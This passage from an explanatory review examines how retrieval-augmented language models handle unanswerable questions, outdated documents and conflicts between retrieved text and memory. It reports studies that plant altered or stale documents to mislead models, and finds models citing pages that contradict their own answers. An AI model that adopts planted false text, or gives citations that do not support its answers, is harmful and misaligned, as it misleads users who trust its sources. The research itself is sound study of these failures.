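Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose share dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. So for most models, search helped far more on answerable questions than it hurt on unanswerable ones, at least in a test with equal numbers of each.

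The harm may arise because most retrieved documents seem to support an answer. Xie and colleagues used a language model to separate such documents from those that indicated there was no answer, for instance by describing a matter as uncertain. Only 13–22% indicated there was no answer, probably because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Models responded appropriately about 90% of the time or more when all the documents for a question indicated that it had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one.

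In *HopRefusalBench*, a separate team (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 889 harder questions. Each question requires two to five steps, one of which is impossible. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. Nine of the ten models declined for the right reason less often with search than without it. Depending on the model, search overturned 20–67% of correct refusals and corrected only 4–17% of the other responses.

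When search led a model to stop refusing, the model didn't always give a wrong answer instead. With search, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of correct refusals fell from 39.6% to 26.8%, but it answered the impossible questions about as often as before (46.7%, compared with 47.4% without search). In 23.3% of cases, it used all eight searches without giving a final response. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, and it answered 72.7% of the questions as though they were valid.

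The results probably understate how well products built on these models perform, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and about one in ten of the questions they checked by hand failed their quality criteria.

### When the question assumes something false

Retrieval should be best at exposing false premises, because a page can contradict them, whereas a page is unlikely to show that a question about Georgia is ambiguous. Xie, Sun and colleagues tested ten models, and all of them did best on questions with false premises, correctly refusing 17–59%, and worst on questions with missing information, correctly refusing 1–12%.

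In the Apple and Duke University study by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, search lowered the share of appropriate responses to false premises from 69.6% to 60.7%. This seems to conflict with the results for FreshPrompt, which more than doubled GPT-4's score on FreshQA's false-premise questions.

The questions' premises may explain the difference. One of the Apple study's questions is "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A model can reject that premise from memory, so searching adds little. But a model trained before the handover can't reject the premise of "How long has Alex Chriss been running PayPal?" from memory, so a retrieved document can add a lot. FreshPrompt's worked examples may also have helped, since the Apple study's basic setup had none.

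Sufficiency doesn't settle how to treat false-premise questions, which Joren and colleagues left out of their analysis of FreshQA. For example, an article about Chriss's appointment gives a start date, from which a model can calculate a plausible length of service. By the definition, the article could therefore count as sufficient for a question whose premise the model should have corrected.

### Instructions, thresholds and training

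The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues compared several versions of this instruction on six models with search.

| Method | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Prompt presents declining as a valid response | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Prompt contains examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
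| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Index contains extra documents indicating that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The three changes to the prompt raised scores by 10 to 13 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by less than two points on the others, so they are worth making unless unanswerable questions are rare. But the models still mishandled more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The extra documents helped less, perhaps because the retriever ranked them poorly.

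Joren and colleagues tried a threshold instead. Their system combines the model's own estimate that its answer is correct with a label for whether the retrieved text is sufficient. The formula is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + d × sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it is not, and the researchers fit a, b and d to past answers. Suppose a = −2, b = 3 and d = 1, and the system declines whenever the score is below 0.5. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.69 if the text is sufficient, so the system gives it. If the text is insufficient, the answer scores 0.45 and the system declines. At a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.67 even with insufficient text, so the system keeps many of the correct answers that come from parametric memory.

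Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on Wikipedia, the combined score improved Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% over confidence alone when the threshold was strict. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, a harder set, the sufficiency label did not improve Gemma's results.

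Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline by training it on 2,000 examples, with 400 of the answers to questions with insufficient text changed to "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the trained model declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and answered 74.8% wrongly, up from 59.4%. The training was unstable and used one small model, so the result doesn't rule out better methods.

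Another approach is to search repeatedly and answer only once the system has sufficient context, as in Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. This suits questions whose answers are spread over several documents, such as one about the specifications of a server that the first document identifies only by a number. It also needs a rule for giving up, as shown by the runs that used all eight searches on impossible questions.

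### Text that is sufficient and wrong

All these methods check whether the evidence is enough to answer the question, and an outdated page can pass that check. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the effect by taking passages that answered a question and replacing the answer with a wrong one of the same type. In a passage about who sang a particular song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The model received each altered passage alongside four others that didn't contain an answer.

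Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, were told to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking them to reason step by step first made little difference.

The test is severe because the prompt told the models to use only the passages, and nothing in the passages contradicted the planted name. A model that answered "Anne Archer" was following its instructions. Larger models might also notice more of the errors, though a wrong name in a fluent passage is hard to spot.

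Setiawan then had the system check the model's own memory by asking the question again without any passages. If the model gives a different answer with a confidence of at least 50 out of 100, the system declines. When the passages were misleading, this cut the share of questions the system answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the system also declined many questions it would have answered correctly.

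For changed facts, this check would withhold correct answers and let stale ones through. Suppose the retriever finds the announcement of Lores's appointment, but the model's answer from memory is "Chriss". The two answers differ, so the system withholds the correct one. If the retriever finds only an old article that names Chriss, the answers match and the system gives the stale one.

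## Why are outdated documents retrieved, and what do they do to the answer?

Suppose a shop extends its return limit from 30 days to 60. The old policy page reads "Customers may return an item within 30 days of purchase", and the new page differs by one digit. Both pages answer the question "How many days do customers have to return an item?", so the retriever has almost no basis for ranking one above the other.

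A keyword formula such as BM25 scores a page by its length and by which of the question's words it contains, how often they appear and how rare they are. These are the same for the two policy pages, so the pages tie. An embedding model gives the pages slightly different vectors, because 30 and 60 are different tokens, but its training never linked that difference to which page is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses the same policy change as an example and describes the two similarity scores as nearly identical. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that the problem also affects legal research, because successive versions of an article of law share most of their words.

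A relevance score measures whether a page is about the right subject, so an outdated page that once answered the question correctly can still score well. It may even score higher than the current page if the question repeats an outdated detail. For example, a customer who asks "Do I still have 30 days?" repeats the number on the old page. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Luna's search for "Alex Chriss" favoured pages about him.

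### Wikipedia's edits as a test

The benchmark *HoH*, short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation" (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), measures how often outdated documents are retrieved. To build it, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. Most edits don't change a fact, so they used simple rules and a small trained classifier to remove spelling corrections, rewordings and the like, which left about 134,000 pairs.

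For each pair, Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a question that the old and new sentences answer differently. One question is who currently serves as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. The finished set has 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, at least one outdated answer and the sentences that support them.

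The team put current and earlier versions of the articles into one index of 219,463 documents and searched it with BM25, with and without a penalty for age. The table shows how often each version appeared in the top five results.

| Ranking | Current version in top five | Outdated version in top five |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| BM25 with a date penalty | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Without dates, the search found the outdated version slightly more often than the current one. The penalty removed many outdated documents, but it also pushed out the current version for about one question in six. Even among the top 50 results, the current version appeared for only 82.9% of questions with the penalty, compared with 95.5% without it.

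The date-weighted search put the current document in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions and the outdated one for 59.0%. An embedding model then chose five passages from the search results. With BGE-M3, the better of the two embedding models tested, those five included the current passage for 73.1% of questions and the outdated one for 55.1%. If BGE-M3 chose from the top 20 documents, as the default setup implies, it kept about 93% of each kind, so it did not favor current documents over outdated ones.

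### One outdated passage among seven

Ouyang and colleagues next fixed the passages by hand to see what the generator did with them. The prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage, asked for an up-to-date answer, and told the model to reply "Unsure" if it wasn't sure. The benchmark counts any other reply that isn't correct as "harmful", which here simply means a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

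| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One current, six distractors | 92.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| One current, one outdated, five distractors | 79.8% | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| One outdated, six distractors | 15.8% | 4.7% | 79.5% |
| None | 9.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |

Replacing one distractor with an outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers. By contrast, increasing the number of distractors from one to six lowered the model's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

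In the last two rows, outdated text alone was worse than no text at all. The model usually said it was unsure when it had no passages, but it gave a confident wrong answer about four times in five when it had an outdated one. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was wrong on only 2.1% of questions without passages, because it declined nearly all of them, and on 66.9% with the outdated passage and six distractors. The error is better attributed to the retriever than to the generator, because an article dated a month or two ago gives no sign that one of its sentences has since changed.

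The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90.1% of the time when the current passage came first and 75.1% when the outdated one did. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the outdated passage first (70.0%, against 42.1%), as did GPT-4o on a smaller sample (81.1%, against 74.7%). An ordering rule that helps one model could therefore make another less accurate.

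HoH's questions were produced automatically, and their quality is uneven. One asks for the opponent in the last match counted in the Jamaican football team's appearance and goal totals, and the answer depends on a note that Wikipedia's editors update after every game. The old and new documents are also versions of the same article, so they are more alike than, for example, an old interview and a new press release. The models tested all date from 2024.

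### Do newer models resist outdated documents?

Newer models still have this problem. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 facts that official sources had reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is *Chevron*, the forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2024. They asked the model about each fact without documents, kept the facts it got right, and asked about those again with one outdated document in the prompt.

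GPT-5.5 got 83 of the medical questions right on its own, but it got 74 of those wrong after it received an outdated document. The model's weights held newer information than the document, so retrieval made its answers more outdated. The same could happen with PayPal. GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned about Enrique Lores in training, but a single old article naming Chriss might override that.

Outdated documents overturned more correct answers when the prompt told the models to follow the document. With no instruction about trusting the documents, they overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With the instruction, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often give that instruction to stop a model from making things up, and it works well when the document is current. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.

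Ahmed and colleagues also took 50 of the reversals and showed the models the same old document with two different question dates, one when the document was still valid and one when it no longer was. Changing the date alone had little effect on whether the models chose the old answer or the new one. But when the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. So large models can apply an expiry date if they have one. A publication date doesn't show when a document expires, since a page from 2023 may still be correct.

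Official rules are a hard case, because several versions exist and each was correct for a while. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. For 116 questions, the prompt stated the wrong version of a rule below clauses retrieved from the real documents. The best model answered 25.1% of these correctly under strict scoring, which also required the correct dates. Replacing the retrieved clauses with the right documents raised the best score only to 27.6%, so poor retrieval explains little of the failure.

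### What a date penalty does to the ranking

The obvious remedy is to lower the score of old pages. HoH's search engine uses a Gaussian decay, which has this general form:

score = relevance × exp(−age² ÷ 2σ²)

Age is in days, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. With σ = 365, a page loses about 39% of its score after one year and 86% after two. In the table below, the first two pages are candidates for a question about a fact that has changed, and the last two are candidates for a question about a fact that hasn't.

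| Page | Relevance | Age in days | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page on a changed fact | 0.80 | 720 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Current page on the same fact | 0.76 | 30 | 0.997 | 0.76 |
| Correct page on a stable fact | 0.90 | 1,100 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Off-topic page | 0.40 | 30 | 0.997 | 0.40 |

The penalty corrects the ranking for the first question, where the outdated page would otherwise have ranked first, 0.80 to 0.76. But for the second question, it puts a new page about something else far above a three-year-old page that answers the question well.

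With σ = 3,650 days (ten years), the correct page on the stable fact scores 0.86 and ranks first. But on the other question, the outdated page scores 0.78 and the current one 0.76, so the outdated page ranks first again. No single value of σ works for both questions, so the penalty has to depend on how quickly the fact in question tends to change.

A penalty based on age also works badly when a fact changed a few months before the question is asked. HoH dates the current version of the Master of the Horse article to 1 July 2024 and the outdated version to 1 June. On 1 November, the date given in the test prompts, the two versions are 123 and 153 days old. With σ = 365, their penalty factors are 0.94 and 0.92, which hardly separates them. With σ = 60, the factors are 0.12 and 0.04, which separates them better, but an off-topic article edited that week would then outrank both. This is probably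 part of why HoH's date penalty lost so many current documents.

### How quickly does the fact change?

To choose σ for each question, a system would need to estimate how long the answer usually lasts. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, tested whether language models can make this estimate. They sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change, such as the chemical symbol for gold. The US president belongs in a class of answers that change every few years.

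Gemma 3 27B, the best of six open models, picked the right class for 52% of the questions and was within one class for 79%. Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, had assigned the labels, and the majority choice of human annotators matched 76% of them in a sample. The 79% is arguably the more useful figure, because being off by one class often wouldn't matter much for a date penalty.

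For 1,121 of the questions, the right class depends on when someone asks. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change every few hours during the Games and then stay the same for years. When given such questions in two different contexts, Gemma chose the right class in both only 15% of the time. A system that stored a single σ for each question would get these wrong.

Another approach is to measure how often web pages change. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives half-lives for pages that answer different kinds of question, meaning the time after which about half of them have changed:

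- real-time questions: 30 seconds
- fast-changing: 3 hours
- medium: 15 hours
- slow-changing: 16 days
- timeless: 22 days

The last figure shows the weakness of the method. Pages about timeless facts change every three weeks even though the facts don't, because sites edit their text for many reasons. The researchers compared copies taken about 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days after the first, so the 30-second and 22-day figures are both extrapolations.

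Knowing exactly how often chief executives change would not be enough to answer the PayPal question. If the job changes hands every few years on average, a one-year-old article is probably still right, but the average gives no way to tell that PayPal is an exception.

### Rerankers and old pages

A reranker could in principle do better than a formula, because it can compare the date of the question with that of each passage. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 19 rerankers. For each of 7,316 questions about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for, the reranker ordered 51 passages, each with its date attached. Only one passage supported the current answer. The others came from older versions of Wikipedia or from parts of the current article that didn't answer the question.

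One question is about the footballer Jeredy Hilterman's latest club as of August 2025. The correct passage is a two-sentence introduction from July 2025 that names Arminia Bielefeld. A 2022 passage headed "Club career" covers his transfers and contracts and ends with a move to NAC Breda. On subject matter alone, the 2022 passage looks like the better match.

An and colleagues scored the rerankers by mean average precision. With one correct passage per question, this is the average of 100 divided by that passage's rank, so a passage ranked first scores 100, second 50 and tenth 10. The best reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 when the questions included phrases such as "most recent", and 58.5 when only the present tense implied that they were about current facts, as in the PayPal question.

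Of the wrong passages that the rerankers placed above the right one, 84–98% were outdated, so off-topic passages weren't the main difficulty. This is weaker evidence that the rerankers prefer old text than it seems, because the share would also be high if most of the fifty wrong passages were outdated to begin with.

The team then compared ways of making Qwen3-Reranker-8B pay attention to dates, on changing facts and on stable ones.

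| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker as released | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Extra score for closeness in date (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Rewritten instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

Adding the date score raised results by 15 points on changing facts and lowered them by 21 points on stable ones. That loss is probably close to the worst case, because the stable questions came from Natural Questions and the team had assigned random dates to the passages for those questions, whereas real dates usually carry at least some information.

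Rewriting the reranker's instruction gave nearly the same gain without any training, since the instruction is ordinary text that developers can change. Over ten rounds, a language model generated new instructions based on the reranker's mistakes, and the program kept those that gave the best balance between the two kinds of question. One of the resulting instructions specifies the latest information available "as of the query's timestamp".

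These gains may shrink in a full system, because a real retriever may miss the correct passage, which FRESCO always includes among its 51 candidates. When Ouyang and colleagues used TempRALM as the retriever on HoH, it cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 55.1% to 24.0%, but the share with the current one also fell, from 73.1% to 47.3%. Ahmed and colleagues got a more modest benefit from a reranker that combined relevance, date and signs that one document had replaced another. It reduced the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points, provided the dates were accurate. Dates on web pages often aren't, since correcting a typo can make an old page look new.

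### Storing versions in the index

The shop knows when it changed its returns policy, so it doesn't need to guess which version is in force. The index can store the date of the change with each passage.

*TimelyRAG* (2026) does this with a validity interval, the period during which a document applies. If the date in the question falls inside the interval, the document gets no penalty, however old it is. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the distance from that date to the nearest end of the interval. The 30-day policy would then rank first for a question about a purchase made under the old rule, which an age penalty could never achieve, and the 60-day policy would rank first for a purchase made today.

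Xu's system also stores the dates between which each passage is valid, and combines four numbers into one score:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links

The time value is 0.05 outside the validity dates, and inside them it starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. Confidence depends on the kind of source, its age and users' feedback, and the last number is higher for passages connected to many others. On a small synthetic test of 138 questions about policies, this scoring put the right passage first 62.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for similarity alone, and stale answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%.

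Under this formula, however, the time value of a policy still in force drops below 0.05 after about 130 days, so it scores worse on that measure than an expired policy. The system also marks replaced passages as deprecated, which may prevent this error in practice, and Xu advises adjusting the weights for subjects where facts last longer. Still, a rule doesn't become less valid as it ages, so there's little reason to keep the age penalty once the index stores real validity dates.

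Dates don't always put versions in the right order. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, point out that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that documentation for an older line of a product often appears after documentation for a newer one. Their index stores the versions and the changes between them as a graph, and directs each question to the version it concerns. According to Xu, this method answered 90% of version-dependent questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

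Deleting old versions would be simpler, and it may be enough for a shop's customer service, but an index of only current text will return today's rule for questions about the past. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* lists this as one way legal retrieval systems fail. Another is storing a full copy of a law for every amendment, which causes the system to return several near-duplicates at once.

In the customs test, the system kept every version but ignored dates in retrieval. When a question named a single rule, GPT-5.2 did about as well with retrieved clauses as with the correct documents (87.7% and 86.6%). When it had to find the rate in force on a particular date, it scored 66.7% with retrieval and 75.3% with the correct documents. When it had to put a series of amendments in order, it scored 31.4% and 66.2%. Sobhani and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to missing clauses, because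 a search for similar text doesn't reliably collect every amendment to a rule.

All these methods need someone to record when a document stops applying. Companies, courts and software projects can often do this. On the open web, an old interview with Alex Chriss has at most a publication date, and nobody marks it as out of date when he leaves his job.

### How long a new page takes to arrive

Sometimes the retriever returns an old page because the new one isn't in the index yet. *LENS* (2026) measures the effect by building an index, adding documents to the collection and then searching with the old index. The two systems that relied on it lost 28.0 and 28.8 points of accuracy. The accuracy of systems that searched the raw text for each question, without an index, changed by at most 2.4 points.

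Some web assistants answer from stored copies of pages, which causes a further delay. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* changed pages on its own test sites and found that the old text could remain in answers for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, and they largely ignore the setting a website uses to limit how long others may keep a copy. They also store failed requests, so a page that is down when an assistant first requests it can stay out of answers after its owner has repaired it.

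Each question in the study included the page's address, so that delay applies only to pages whose address the assistant already has. Someone who just asks who runs PayPal also has to wait for a search engine to find and index the announcement, and the study didn't time that step. Until then, every page the retriever can find names Alex Chriss, so a date penalty or reranker can't help.

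## Why does a model repeat the old answer when the new one has been retrieved?

A model can still answer "Alex Chriss" after a search returns the announcement of Enrique Lores's appointment. There are two main explanations. The model may answer from the list of search results without opening the announcement. Or it may read the announcement, but the name in its weights influences the answer more than the name on the page.

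The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the model isn't reading the retrieved page, a developer can change the search tool or the harness so that the page's text gets into the model's input. If the model reads the text but relies more on what it learned in training, more text may not help, and the fix is probably to change the training.

### The same search results for every model

Walters and colleagues, at Imperial College London, designed a test in which the current answer is always available to the model. The test uses 225 changed facts: 62 from US drug labels, 52 about company finances, 47 about athletes' transfers, 43 about deaths, 13 about changes of senior executives and 8 about whether a chemical causes cancer.

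For 223 of the facts, the team ran one search, saved ten results and gave every model the identical list. For 62 of these facts, the page with the current answer wasn't among the ten, so they replaced the last result with it. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, including gemma-4-31b with and without its reasoning mode. They also tested Luna on the same questions with OpenAI's live search.

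Without search, Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right, or 23.3%. With search, every configuration reached 86–95%.

| Model | Correct on open questions | Searched but opened no page | Answers with an unfaithful citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna with OpenAI's search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
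| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

The first column covers open questions such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", and the other two cover every type of prompt. The models differ much more in how many pages they open than in how often they answer correctly.

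### Answering without opening a page

Luna gave its stale answer about PayPal after one search, without opening any page, and cited an outdated article.

Across the seven configurations that used the saved results, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% were stale when it had opened and cited one. The gap was widest for athletes' transfers. Among the open-weight models, 53 of 262 answers from snippets alone named the old club, compared with 1 of 48 that cited an opened page.

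These figures don't prove that opening a page prevents stale answers, since the model that opened the fewest pages, qwen3-8b, is also the weakest. Of the search result lists about transfers, 72% had the new club in at least one snippet and 70% had the old one. A model that repeats the old club may therefore be copying a retrieved snippet rather than relying on memory.

For drug labels, only 8% of the result lists had the new wording in a snippet, so a model usually has to open a result to see it.

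Some questions also seem to mislead many models. On prompts where Luna had given a stale answer with OpenAI's search, 12.9% of answers in the saved-results test were also stale, compared with 5.0% on prompts Luna had passed. So the cause is partly in the question or the available pages, although models trained on similar text may also share outdated memories.

### Citations that contradict the answer

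A model can cite a page that contradicts its answer, which makes the citation unfaithful. On open questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 for current answers.

In those 27 cases, the model linked to a page that contradicted its answer. Users would find the error if they clicked the link, but not if they took the link itself as a sign of accuracy. This also suggests that many stale answers don't come from the cited page, since copying from that page would have given a different answer.

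The PayPal citation is harder to catch because the article was outdated and presumably named Chriss, so a user who checked it would find support for the wrong answer.

### Giving the model the page

To separate reading from memory, Walters and colleagues took 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked three models whether a claim naming the old club was accurate. Each model answered without evidence, then with the ten search results, then with the player's Wikipedia page already in the prompt. The table shows how often each model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

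| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and none recurred when the page was in the prompt. That is strong evidence for the first explanation, at least for this model and these simple facts. The improvement may slightly overstate the benefit of having the page, because the prompt also left out the nine other search results, some of which named the old club.

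Qwen still failed on eight claims when given the right page, so not seeing the page can't fully explain its failures. Memory doesn't obviously explain them either, because Qwen endorsed only one outdated claim when it had no evidence. A player's page also lists former clubs, and a small model may misread it.

### Looking inside the layers

Walters and colleagues then looked for competition between the old and new answers inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers at every position in the text. After the last layer, the model converts each list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next.

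The logit lens applies this final step early, to the list of numbers partway up the stack. ("Logit" is the technical name for a score.) The result shows roughly which token would score highest if the remaining layers left the list unchanged.

The test again used player transfers. Each prompt contained a short fact sheet that named the player's old club, followed by a question about the current one. A second version added the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. The researchers tracked the model's scores for the old and current clubs just before it wrote its answer.

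Anthony Gordon, for example, moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Near the final layer of qwen3-8b, adding the retrieved page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, a relative gain of 21.55 for Barcelona, and the model answered "Barcelona". On the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered with Newcastle.

The next table shows each club's rank among all possible tokens just before the final layer, as a median over the cases. A rank of 1 means the most likely token.

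| Model | Outcome | Cases | Rank of new club | Rank of old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8b | Updated | 40 | 1 | 9 |
| qwen3-8b | Kept old club | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Updated | 23 | 1 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Kept old club | 34 | 134 | 50 |
| gemma-4-31b | Updated | 62 | 1 | over 3,000 |
| gemma-4-31b | Kept old club | 9 | 69 | 5 |

In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

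In all three models, the page raised the new club's score even when the final answer was wrong, but it did much less to lower the old club's score. In gemma-4-31b, the page cut the old club's score by about 21 points on average when the model updated its answer and by only half a point when it didn't.

### Why the layers don't settle the cause

The crossover is consistent with the model taking in the new answer and the old one then overriding it. However, the last layers produce the answer, so the old club must finish ahead in almost any case where the model names it. The new club's earlier lead is more informative, but it appeared in only two of the three models.

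The experiment also can't isolate the effect of memory, because the fact sheet put the old club in the prompt. The model might have copied "Newcastle United" from the sheet rather than recalled it from training, in which case the conflict was between two pieces of text in the prompt.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible results for some models, and that earlier layers may represent the same information in a different form from later ones. Walters and colleagues also used a second readout, the Jacobian lens, which showed a similar pattern but has numerical weaknesses. In a third to a half of replies, the model's first token was not on their list of possible first tokens for a club, often because the reply began with a formatting mark or a word like "FC". This may explain why neither club ranked near the top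 in gpt-oss-20b's failures.

To test for a cause, researchers would change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, for instance, they copy the numbers at one layer from a successful run into a failed one. If that corrected the answer, the copied numbers would be part of the cause. Walters and colleagues didn't do this, and they present their readouts as a description of the failure.

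Research that intervenes on a model's internal components has not yet found a simple mechanism. One idea is that some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, mostly promote remembered facts while others promote facts from the prompt. If so, switching off the "memory heads" should make a model follow its documents. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments by Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong in which heads changed roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between memory and prompt, so adjusting a single head did not reliably steer a model.

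### Memory over the document

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues studied this conflict in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), before search-augmented assistants became common. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

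They measured this with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substituted one 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 29%. The ratio leaves out the other answers, which were common. The altered passages seemed to disrupt the models' answers even when the models didn't give the original one.

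On questions close to the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Models trained with less relevant passages were also more likely to ignore the passage later, presumably because the passages had often not helped in training.

These were older models that the researchers had trained further on question sets, and the test gave them credit for answering that the US went to war with Taiwan. A model that kept "Germany" failed to follow the passage, but its answer was reasonable.

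### A false document over correct memory

A model that trusts every document will also repeat the documents' errors. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They changed the answer in each document by different amounts, from plausible errors to absurd ones, and asked each question with and without the document.

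When GPT-4o knew the right answer and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o kept its own answer 4.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.2%. By this measure, these 2024 models were far more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one.

Models followed a document less often when its answer was further from their own or when they were more confident in their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when given a document altered to show that dose, but 20 mg when the altered document gave 300 mg.

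These tendencies help a model reject errors but could also make it reject real changes. A model may be very confident in the answer "Alex Chriss", and a company's revenue can change so much in a quarter that the new figure looks like a mistake.

More recent models still tend to accept a single false document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Some of the facts were obscure, so a model may not have known the correct answer, but four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even for the best-known subjects.

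Two changes to the prompt affected how often the models followed the false sentence. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models kept their own answers more often when the subject was well known. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the share of false sentences they followed fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

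Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why the earlier studies disagree. Swapping one name, as Longpre and colleagues did, leaves a passage whose other details still fit the original answer, and that mismatch can make the model less likely to follow the passage. A fluent false passage has no such mismatch, and models usually follow it. The models and their training also changed a great deal between the studies, which may explain as much of the disagreement.

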